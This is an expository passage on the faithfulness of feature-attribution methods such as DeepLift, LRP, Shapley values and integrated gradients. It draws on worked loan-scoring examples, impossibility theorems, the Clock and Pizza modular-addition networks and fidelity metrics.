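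DeepLift assigns credit according to how much each unit differs from its reference value. In *g*, the two inner units rise by 2 and 1, and the last step passes on their difference unchanged, so the inputs get 2 and −1. In *f*, the inner units rise by 3 and 1, which moves their combined value from −1 to 1. The last step turns −1 into 0, so the output rises by 1 instead of 2, and DeepLift halves the credits from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

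DeepLift has responded to a real difference in the steps, but responding to the steps doesn't guarantee describing them accurately. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) show this with LRP in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four pictures in a grid and built an image classifier in which the part that classifies one picture has no connection to the other three. LRP correctly gave almost all the credit to the connected picture.

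They then inserted a layer in which most units copy what the classifier already used. Two extra units add up the signals from the disconnected pictures, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so they cancel at the next step and the outputs stay the same. The version of LRP they tested passes credit only to units that contribute positively, so most of the credit went through the extra unit with the plus sign to pictures that could not affect the output.

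A breakdown can also attribute most of a loan applicant's score to an input that doesn't affect it. Suppose a program computes 3·D and ignores inquiries, and someone rewrites it as 3·D + 100·Q − 100·Q, where D and Q are 1 if the applicant has a delinquency or inquiries, respectively, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, the positive contributions are 3 and 100. Dividing the 3 points in that proportion gives about 0.09 to delinquency and 2.91 to inquiries. The rewritten program does add 100·Q, but the breakdown leaves out the subtraction that cancels it.

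### Virtue or source of the gap

Invariance is desirable when the question is about outputs. If two lenders' programs score everyone identically, an applicant should get the same reasons for a refusal from either lender, and tidying the code without changing the scores should not change the refusal letters.

A developer who wants to change how the program combines H and U has to know whether it multiplies them or takes points back. An invariant method ignores this difference, so Sundararajan and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe what such a method ignores as "unimportant aspects of the models". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's own at each layer. By that definition, only the aspects an invariant method ignores matter. Sundararajan and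 colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

Invariance is therefore a sensible rule for dividing credit, but it also prevents the division from describing the steps. An invariant method must give the two loan programs the same breakdown, which cannot be faithful to both because their steps differ.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports the doubt that there is any fact about which steps a program takes. If any translation between a network's internal states and an algorithm's steps is allowed, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm. The first loan program, for example, never computes the gap between H and U, but anyone can work it out from H and U, so a liberal enough translation would count it as present.

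The doubt goes away for the loan programs if a step has to be a value the program computes separately. It is harder to say which translations should count for a trained network, so anyone who claims an explanation is faithful has to say which ones they allow.

### The premise that would turn fidelity into faithfulness

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the model assumption, describe it as one that other researchers rely on, and leave its validity for later discussion.

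If two deterministic programs take the same steps on the same input, they return the same score. A proposed account of all the steps a model takes must therefore be wrong if following it leads to a different score from the model's.

The other half of the model assumption, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, is false for the two loan programs, but inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires it. Under the assumption, if a formula multiplies H by U and matches all sixteen of the lender's scores, the lender's program must multiply them too. Without the assumption, the lender may be running the program that takes points back.

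A weaker premise would be enough, that no two programs the lender might be running produce the same scores by different steps. If the analyst knows that the lender uses a points table, with a fixed number of points for each problem, five queries reveal the whole table, one for an applicant with no problems and one for each of the four problems alone. But the analyst has to learn this from something other than the scores. Scores can rule out a points table but cannot prove that the lender uses one, since a stored list of sixteen scores could match any points table.

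The model assumption also affects how to judge DeepLift. Jacovi and Goldberg use this assumption to conclude that a method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions. DeepLift fails this test on the networks *f* and *g*. Without the assumption, treating *f* and *g* differently is desirable in a method that describes a network's steps.

### What a breakdown loses about the scores

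A breakdown doesn't contain enough information to recover the scores either. The joint penalty, 4·H·U, and the either-or penalty, 4·max(H, U), have the same Shapley values, and both belong to a larger family:

2(H + U) + *c*·|H − U|

The term with *c* matters only when exactly one of the two problems is present. The problem switched on first adds *c* and the second removes it, so the term adds zero to each problem's average over the two orders, and both Shapley values are 2 for every *c*.

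| *c* | Score with one problem | Score with both | Drop when the applicant corrects one | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (joint penalty) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 0 (2 points each) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 (either-or penalty) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | −8 | 2 and 2 |

In the last row, correcting a problem makes the score 8 points worse. No sensible lender would want this rule, but the breakdown alone does not exclude it.

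A Shapley breakdown loses much of the information in a model's scores, even for a small model. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of those scores. With four features, there are sixteen scores and four Shapley values, so the scores can change in twelve independent ways without changing the breakdown. With ten features, there are 1,014 such ways.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for numerical features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider local questions, about how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. An applicant deciding whether to pay down a credit card asks such a question, as does a developer who suspects that a model is using a watermark on an X-ray.

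Their main theorem has three conditions:

- **Completeness:** the entries add up to the difference between the score for the case and the average score over the baseline, which can be one reference profile or a population.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's entry depends only on its own function.
- **A rich model class:** the models that the analyst cannot rule out include ones that behave in any way of interest near the case and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

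The baseline must also include some values outside the local range. Shapley values with a fixed reference or independent draws are complete and linear, and so are integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth functions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain slopes because they are not both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional draws but leave it to future work.

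Two curves illustrate the idea of the proof. Let *u* be utilization as a fraction, with the reference at 0 and the applicant at 0.5. Model A scores 4*u*. Model B scores 12*u* up to *u* = 0.25 and 4 − 4*u* above that. Both give 0 at the reference and 2 at the applicant's value, so completeness requires an entry of 2 in both cases, and linearity keeps it at 2 when other features add points. But paying down the balance to *u* = 0.4 lowers the applicant's score from 2 to 1.6 under model A and raises it from 2 to 2.4 under model B.

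The general proof works in the same way. The entry depends partly on scores far from the case, so for any behavior near the case, tilting a straight segment outside the local range can bring the entry to any chosen number. A positive entry therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, nor does an entry of zero imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published study of clinical trials that made the second inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules made no difference to survival.

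They summarize the theorem by saying that a reader of the breakdown can do no better than random guessing. Suppose a reader sees the entry of 2 and has to say whether the score is rising or falling at *u* = 0.5. Let *p* be the probability that the reader answers "falling". The entry is the same for both models, so *p* is too. The reader is right about B with probability *p* and about A with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the breakdown. By the theorem, no way of reading a breakdown can raise this sum above 1 when each probability is taken for the hardest model of its kind.

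This result therefore describes only the worst case. It doesn't mean that people who read breakdowns are wrong half the time about the models lenders use, and they can always be right about a linear model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme examples, such as the curves *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, the entry has the opposite sign from the slope at least 28% of the time if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between ½ and 1.

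They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For twenty cases per dataset, they checked whether the entries showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. These results are evidence that the theorem matters beyond contrived curves, although they come from small networks and questions about one feature at a time.

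They propose querying the model directly. An applicant who wants to know the score at *u* = 0.4 can submit a profile with *u* = 0.4. For broader questions, such as whether a feature matters anywhere within some range, an analyst can try many random values. If the output cannot change too steeply, any noticeable effect must extend over a stretch of values, and enough random queries will probably hit it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries would detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, succeeding more than 90% of the time when such an effect exists and never raising a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

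Querying a model directly can therefore answer questions about outputs that a breakdown cannot. But queries return only outputs, so they don't distinguish the two loan programs any better than a breakdown does.

### Replies and later results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds directly to the theorem, calling it unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. This undersells the theorem, since model B is just two straight lines. The paper also presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and makes a useful proposal to give credit to groups of features. In the family of penalties above, a single entry of 4 for short history and high utilization together is correct for every *c*, because correcting both always removes 4 points. The entry does not specify the effect of correcting only one.

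Another approach is to repair the Shapley value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) responds to a separate set of negative results by Huang and Marques-Silva, and argues that corrected SHAP scores avoid the known shortcomings. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would still apply to a corrected score if the score were complete and linear and the model class were rich.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, verified in the proof-checking language Lean, for models that are about equally accurate but not functionally equivalent. When two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking of the features must then change between runs or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unordered. Direct queries don't remove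 this problem, because the models respond differently.

Some practitioners object to the standard implied by such results. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay for people who build models, calls this standard "explainability perfectionism" and treats the known flaws mostly as guidance for research. This is a fair defense of exploratory work, where a developer can follow up a misleading entry with another query, but an applicant who receives only the breakdown usually can't do that.

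Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the most general later treatment in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models the analyst considers possible and ask which ones an explanation rules out. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the score for the explained case already does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function may bend right next to the point where the analyst measured the slope. They become informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited.

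These results suggest that the analyst's limited prior knowledge of the model is a bigger problem than the choice of method. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations with facts about the model, such as how stable its outputs are. The usefulness of such a fact depends on how tightly it limits the model's behavior. If the lender guarantees only that the score never changes by more than 12 points per unit of utilization, models A and B both remain possible. If the guarantee is 4 points per unit, a 2-point rise between *u* = 0 and *u* = 0.5 is the largest possible, so the score must rise at the full rate throughout that range. This rules out model B, and the applicant can conclude that paying down the balance will help.

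## Experiments on models whose workings are known

Researchers can check a breakdown against a model's steps only if they know those steps. They therefore test breakdowns on models simple enough to read, hand-built networks, and small trained networks they have reverse-engineered.

### Readable models as answer keys

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, used a decision tree as the answer key. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a case, and each answer determines the next question. In their example, a tree classifies a patient as diabetic after checking the patient's glucose level and number of pregnancies, so those two are the "true features" for that patient. They compared the true features with the ones that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, using two proportions:

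- **Recall:** the share of the true features that appear in the explanation.
- **Precision:** the share of the explanation's features that are true features.

An explanation that lists glucose and age scores one half on both. Neither LIME nor SHAP performed clearly better, and the results depended on the model, the explanation method and the complexity of the data.

Comparing a breakdown with the path through a tree tests faithfulness, because the path records the steps the tree took. A breakdown can fail this test even if it is right about the outputs. Suppose a lender's tree splits on recent inquiries, then splits on delinquency in both branches, and the two branches give the same scores. Inquiries are on every path, but changing them never changes a score. Their correct Shapley value is 0, and the test would count them as a feature the explanation missed.

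A larger comparison by the same group covered 35 readable models trained on 14 public datasets. It added linear and logistic regression and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as unrelated when combining their evidence. SHAP did best on the trees and beat LIME on naive Bayes, while LIME did better on the regressions. The features either method ranked highest usually mattered to the model, but the lists left out others that mattered, and the full rankings were often wrong.

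SHAP did poorly on the regressions partly because the answer key ranked features by coefficient size, while Shapley values also depend on how far a case's feature values are from the average. Suppose a delinquency adds 3 points and many inquiries add 2.5, and that 90% of applicants have a delinquency but only half have many inquiries. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 for the delinquency and 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 for the inquiries. Delinquency therefore ranks first in the answer key and second in the breakdown. Both rankings are correct, since the first is based on how many points each feature adds and the second on how far each feature moves this applicant's score from the average.

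Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty in a more recent test, reported in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an explainable boosting machine on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. This model adds up a separate term for each feature and for some pairs of features, so anyone can read each feature's overall importance directly from it. They applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the same model and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

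KernelSHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 explanation samples to 0.870 with 500. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.870 means that KernelSHAP ordered about 93% of feature pairs correctly. LIME's τ stayed near 0.626, or about 81% of pairs, at every sample size. The overlap between LIME's ten strongest features and the true ten was 0.45 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either), which means they shared about six features.

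Bin Tareaf and colleagues also report that TreeSHAP leveled off at 0.884, but they applied it to a different model trained on the same data. Some of that shortfall may accurately reflect differences between the two models.

### Networks built by hand

For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote neural networks by hand so that each would do one known thing. One network takes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of a numerical feature, as when the importance of a client's salary depends on age group. In a third, one feature can cancel another. Other networks apply logical rules, such as AND, where every condition must hold. The table gives each method's average squared error against the expected breakdown.

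| Method | Weighted sum | Interacting features | Canceling features | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME with a linear surrogate | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

All four methods are correct for the weighted sum but differ when features interact, as short history and high utilization did. The top two rows are both estimates of the Shapley value, so the large gaps between them must come from how the software estimates it.

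The zeros for integrated gradients are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lee and colleagues worked out the expected breakdowns by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, which is itself one of the methods under discussion. For the lender's joint penalty, switching off one feature at a time would give an answer key of 4 and 4. The Shapley breakdown of 2 and 2 would then count as an error, even though those are the correct Shapley values.

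Hand-built networks are better at catching plain mistakes. In one of them, some inputs add the same amount to every class and so cannot affect the prediction. The version of DeepLift in Captum, a popular software library, assigned those inputs high importance, resulting in an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step in the wrong place, and moving it reduced the error to 0.

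They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. On the canceling features, integrated gradients had an error of 0.060 for the trained networks and 0.175 for the hand-built one. The researchers suspect training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, but integrated gradients depend on the function a network computes and, except at sharp corners in that function, not on how its neurons compute it. A likelier explanation is that the networks give different outputs for inputs on the line between the reference and the case.

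### Two ways to add around a clock

The hand-built networks differ in what they compute. Testing whether a breakdown can detect a difference in how a model computes requires two models that give the same answers by different steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a pair by training small networks to add modulo 59. The inputs are two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 58, and the correct answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 59. Adding hours on a clock works the same way with 12 in place of 59, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

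Nobody told the networks how to add. In training, both networks came to represent the numbers as points around a circle, but they used the circle differently. The network that Zhong and colleagues call Model B uses an algorithm known as the Clock, shown here for 10 + 3 on a 12-hour face:

1. Place each number on the circle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles, which gives 390°, the same direction as 30°. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it does this by multiplying them, as in cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.
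3. Give each possible answer a score that is higher the closer its angle is to the result, and choose the highest. The hour at 30° is 1.

Model A uses what they call the Pizza algorithm:

1. Place each number on the circle, as before.
2. Find the point halfway between the two. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.067), in the direction of 15°. That is half of 30°. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on a single line through the center, like the middle line of two opposite pizza slices.
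3. Double the angle using absolute values. The horizontal coordinate of the new point is |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183. The same calculation with the circle turned by 45° gives a vertical coordinate of 0.095. The new point is in the direction of about 27°.
4. Score the possible answers by angle and choose the highest. The nearest hour is again 1, at 30°.

Model B multiplies and Model A takes absolute values, just as one loan program computes 4·*H*·*U* and the other computes 2(*H* + *U*) − 2|*H* − *U*|. The networks differ in this way because of their architectures. Model B's attention can scale one input by an amount calculated from the inputs, which lets it multiply. Model A's attention is fixed, so it relies on layers that replace negative numbers with 0, which can easily be used to compute absolute values.

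The Pizza is weak when the two numbers being added are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are exact opposites, so their halfway point is the center, which has no direction. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but the halfway point between near-opposites is so close to the center that small errors matter. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

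That experiment also supports their account of the steps. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

### One breakdown for both networks

Suppose both networks answer all 3,481 pairs correctly. An analyst who sees only the answers wants to know how much each input contributed to the answer being *c*. The analyst scores the output 1 if the answer is *c* and 0 otherwise, and draws missing inputs uniformly at random from the 59 numbers.

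With neither input known, the answer is *c* with probability 1/59. Knowing *a* doesn't help, because exactly one of the 59 values of *b* gives *c*, and the same goes for knowing only *b*. With both known the probability is 1. The Shapley value of *a*, averaged over the two orders, is

φ_a = ½(1/59 − 1/59) + ½(1 − 1/59) = 29/59 ≈ 0.49.

The entry for *b* is the same, and the two entries add up to 58/59, the full rise from 1/59 to 1. This breakdown makes sense for addition, where neither number is useful without the other. Both networks get the same breakdown, as they must by the query-only argument.

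The networks do more than name an answer, however. They give a score to each of the 59 possible answers, and those scores differ. Let *w* = 2π*k*/59, where the whole number *k* sets how far apart neighboring numbers are on the circle. For one circle, up to scale, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the distance from the center to the midpoint between the two inputs, so the network's scores for the right answer depend on how far apart the inputs are.

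A Shapley breakdown of these finer scores only partly reveals the difference. For the right answer, both formulas still give each input half of the total. The total is always 1 in the Clock, but in the Pizza it shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. An analyst would have to compare the totals of many breakdowns to notice this.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures that clearly separate the networks. One of them, gradient symmetricity, takes the slopes of an answer's score with respect to the positions of *a* and *b*, and measures how nearly the two lists of slopes point in the same direction. The Pizza uses only the halfway point, so moving *a* has the same effect as moving *b*, and the measure should be 100%. The Clock multiplies, so the slopes for *a* depend on where *b* is, and vice versa. For one circle, the similarity is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages 0 over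 all pairs.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores of correct answers. It divides the typical spread of these scores among pairs the same distance apart by their spread among all pairs. A low value means that distance explains most of the variation, as in the Pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley breakdown of "the answer is *c*" | 29/59 and 29/59 | 29/59 and 29/59 |
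| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Input sensitivity can therefore provide evidence about the mechanism if the analyst has detailed enough outputs and measures the right property of them. The analyst can compute distance irrelevance from the scores alone, but gradient symmetricity also requires access to the learned positions of the numbers inside the network.

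The evidence still falls short of proof, because a program that ran the Clock and multiplied each score by the Pizza's extra factor would look like a Pizza when measured by distance irrelevance. Zhong and colleagues knew what pattern to look for because they had worked out both algorithms, and they describe a low distance irrelevance as "highly suggestive". They define a Pizza by the pattern in its outputs rather than by its exact circuit.

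Most of their networks were neither clear Clocks nor clear Pizzas. Among one-layer transformers that answered every validation pair correctly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two, three and four layers, the figures were 10%, 12% and 6%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the algorithms behind those layouts for later work. Inferring a network's algorithm from its perfect answers would usually have given the wrong one.

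### Many correct descriptions of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption, implicit so far, that each network has one mechanism, which an explanation gets right or wrong. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the loan example, this is the gap |*H* − *U*|. A person could compute it as "either one, but not both" or as "*H* without *U*, or *U* without *H*".

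The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for explanations using two common methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

They first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every answer correctly without the rest. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that always matched the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

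They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. Replacing those neurons' activity with their activity from another input had to change the network's output exactly as if the corresponding step in the algorithm had changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

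Two circuits count as different in these numbers even if they differ by a single connection, which inflates the variety. But the search ignored readings in which several neurons jointly represent one gate, so it missed some. The researchers know every weight and can calculate the activity of every neuron, so they know exactly what the network computes at the finest level. The disagreement starts when they try to summarize that arithmetic in a few logical steps.

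As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of conflicting explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

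Several 2026 papers study this question in language models, and their results differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that implement identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs. Researchers who intervene inside the model therefore face the same problem as those who must choose a substitute for a missing feature.

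Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that one network can have several explanations. If the goal is to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. But anyone who says that a network "really" computes XOR in one particular way needs a stricter standard than those the 45,543 readings and the 159 matches already meet.

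### Faithful at which level?

Researchers disagree about how to describe the Clock and the Pizza themselves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can together identify a number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

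The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59, which is prime and can't be split up in this way. In the approximate version, each neuron responds in a wave pattern, most strongly when the sum is in a certain spread-out set of numbers. Neurons with different wave frequencies pick out different sets, and the right answer is the number these sets have in common. McCracken and colleagues found these wave patterns in the first layer of Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. Over a wide range of training conditions, they could replace the neurons with idealized waves without losing accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

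Zhong and colleagues describe how a network combines two inputs on one circle, and McCracken and colleagues describe how it combines clues from several circles, so the second account doesn't refute the first. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard graph-search procedure, which a programmer can implement with different data structures.

They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, how it solves it, and the physical parts that carry out the solution. The borders between these levels aren't sharp. McCracken and colleagues, for example, call their account an algorithm but place it at the level of the problem the network solves.

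*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that these networks all compute the same geometric map from two positions to one but use different intermediate representations. Even under this hypothesis, the networks differ in the intermediate steps, which are what matter for faithfulness.

Calling an explanation faithful therefore requires saying at which level it is faithful, as the two loan programs illustrate. The claims below concern how these programs treat the applicant with both a short history and high utilization.

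| Claim about the program | Program that multiplies | Program that takes points back |
|---|---|---|
| It adds 4 points because both problems are present | True | True |
| It multiplies *H* by *U* | True | False |
| It adds 2 points for each problem and takes none back | False | True |

A reader might infer the last claim from the Shapley entries of 2 and 2, but only one of the two programs performs the steps that the claim describes.

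The top row is enough for a lender that only wants to know whether the penalty depends on both problems, but a developer who wants to rewrite the penalty also needs the rows below.

### From toy networks to scoring models

A good result on a readable model is weak evidence that a method will work on a model that scores loan applicants. As Velmurugan and colleagues warn, a method that works on a small tree may fail on something more complicated. A bad result carries over better. If LIME puts about a fifth of the pairs of features in the wrong order for a model that adds up simple terms, nobody should assume without testing it that it does better on a neural network.

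The modular addition networks are unusual because they can answer every possible question correctly. Two credit models trained on real, noisy data will almost never give identical scores, so an analyst who can submit enough profiles will find differences. Those differences do not by themselves reveal the steps each model follows, and the analyst would not have two worked-out algorithms to compare with the scores, as Zhong and colleagues did. Outsiders also often see less than the full score. An applicant who learns only "approved" or "refused" is in much the same position as someone who sees the networks' answers but not the scores behind them.

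It is harder to say how common competing descriptions are in scoring models. Méloux and colleagues worked with tiny networks and accept that larger ones may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. A model made of decision trees, which is common for tabular data, consists of exact steps that anyone with the file can follow. But it may contain hundreds of trees, and a person who wants a shorter account has to decide what to leave out, as the researchers did with XOR.

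Some scoring problems may not need a separate explanation. On the health survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how often each of ten models gave a person who had had a heart attack a higher score than one who hadn't. Without two features that revealed the outcome, the readable model did so in 84.3% of pairs and the best of the others in 84.4%. A lender with data like these could use the readable model and take the reasons for a refusal directly from its terms.

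## Tests that compare a breakdown with the model's outputs

Most scoring models are too complicated for researchers to read the correct explanation from the model itself. They can instead test an explanation by submitting more profiles and checking whether the scores match what it implies. Mathematical conditions alone aren't enough. A breakdown that gave each of the applicant's four problems 9.5/4 = 2.375 points would add up correctly and be the same for every implementation, but it wouldn't show which problem matters. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, make a similar point about image classifiers and conclude that researchers have to estimate fidelity by experiment.

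### Comparing a surrogate with the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so an analyst can compare it with the model directly. When the outputs are decisions, fidelity is usually the share of cases in which the two agree. When the outputs are numbers, a common measure is

R² = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the model and *g* is the surrogate. R² is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if the surrogate does no better than repeating the model's average score.

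R² and agreement on decisions can rank two surrogates differently. Suppose one surrogate for the lender's model is a points table made from the Shapley entries: 2 for a short history (H), 2 for high utilization (U), 3 for a delinquency (D) and 2.5 for many inquiries (Q). Another surrogate uses the same table but subtracts 1 point from every total, which makes it the best linear fit to the sixteen profiles. R² is 0.71 for the plain table and 0.85 for the adjusted one. But if the lender refuses everyone who scores 5.5 or more, the plain table reproduces all sixteen decisions and the adjusted one gets one wrong. It gives 4.5 to an applicant with only a delinquency and many inquiries, whom the lender refuses because the model's score is 5.5.

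### Changing, removing and keeping features

A breakdown is a list of numbers and not a model, so an analyst first has to decide what it predicts. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats each entry as a prediction of how the score responds to a change:

infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²].

Here *s* is the score, *I* is a random change to the inputs, and φ·*I* is the drop in the score that the entries φ predict for that change. Lower values are better.

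If each change corrects one of the applicant's problems, the breakdown that changes one feature at a time has an infidelity of 0, because its entries are exactly the drops those changes produce. The Shapley breakdown is off by 2 for H and for U, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If each change corrects all four problems at once, the Shapley entries add up to the actual drop of 9.5, so their infidelity is 0. The other breakdown's entries add up to 13.5, which is off by 4, so its infidelity is 16.

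Other tests ignore the size of the entries and use only the features that a breakdown ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two of them in 2020 for explanations of text classifiers, and researchers now apply them to tabular data as well. *CID* (2025), for example, uses them to compare SHAP and LIME with newer methods. For a set *R* of named features:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

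sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing important features should lower the score. A low value is good for sufficiency because the important features alone should sustain the score. In the loan example, removing a feature means setting it to its reference value of 0.

Removing D and Q lowers the applicant's score by 5.5 points, and removing H and D lowers it by 7, so H and D do better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only D and Q lowers the score by 4, and keeping only H and D lowers it by 6.5, so D and Q do better on sufficiency. The two tests rank the pairs differently because the joint penalty requires both H and U, so it disappears when H is removed and also when H is kept without U.

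DeYoung and colleagues measure the drop in the predicted class's probability instead of in the log-odds. This applicant's probability of default is 99.99%, and it falls to 98.2% without D and Q and to 92.4% without H and D. The order is the same as with log-odds, but when the probability starts this close to 100%, removing even important features barely changes it.

Deletion and insertion curves use the whole ranking. For deletion, the analyst removes the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For insertion, the analyst starts from the reference profile and restores the features in the same order, and a large area is better. With *d* features and equal weight on each step, the two areas are:

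deletion = (1/(*d* + 1)) · Σ *s*(*x* with the top *k* features removed)

insertion = (1/(*d* + 1)) · Σ *s*(*x* with only the top *k* features kept)

where each sum runs from *k* = 0 to *d*. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops in the score instead of the scores that remain.

The table shows the results of these tests for three of the applicant's breakdowns. The sequential breakdown switches U before H, so it gives 4 points to H and none to U. The table reports infidelity for changes that each correct one problem, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the two highest-ranked features.

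| Breakdown | Ranking | Infidelity (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Sufficiency (low) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | H, U, D, Q | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| In sequence, U before H | H, D, Q, U | 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value | D, Q, H, U | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Each breakdown comes first on at least one test. The breakdown that changes one feature at a time comes last on comprehensiveness, although it ranks features by how much removing each one lowers the score. Its top two features are H and U, and once either is removed, removing the other has no further effect.

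### Three choices behind each test

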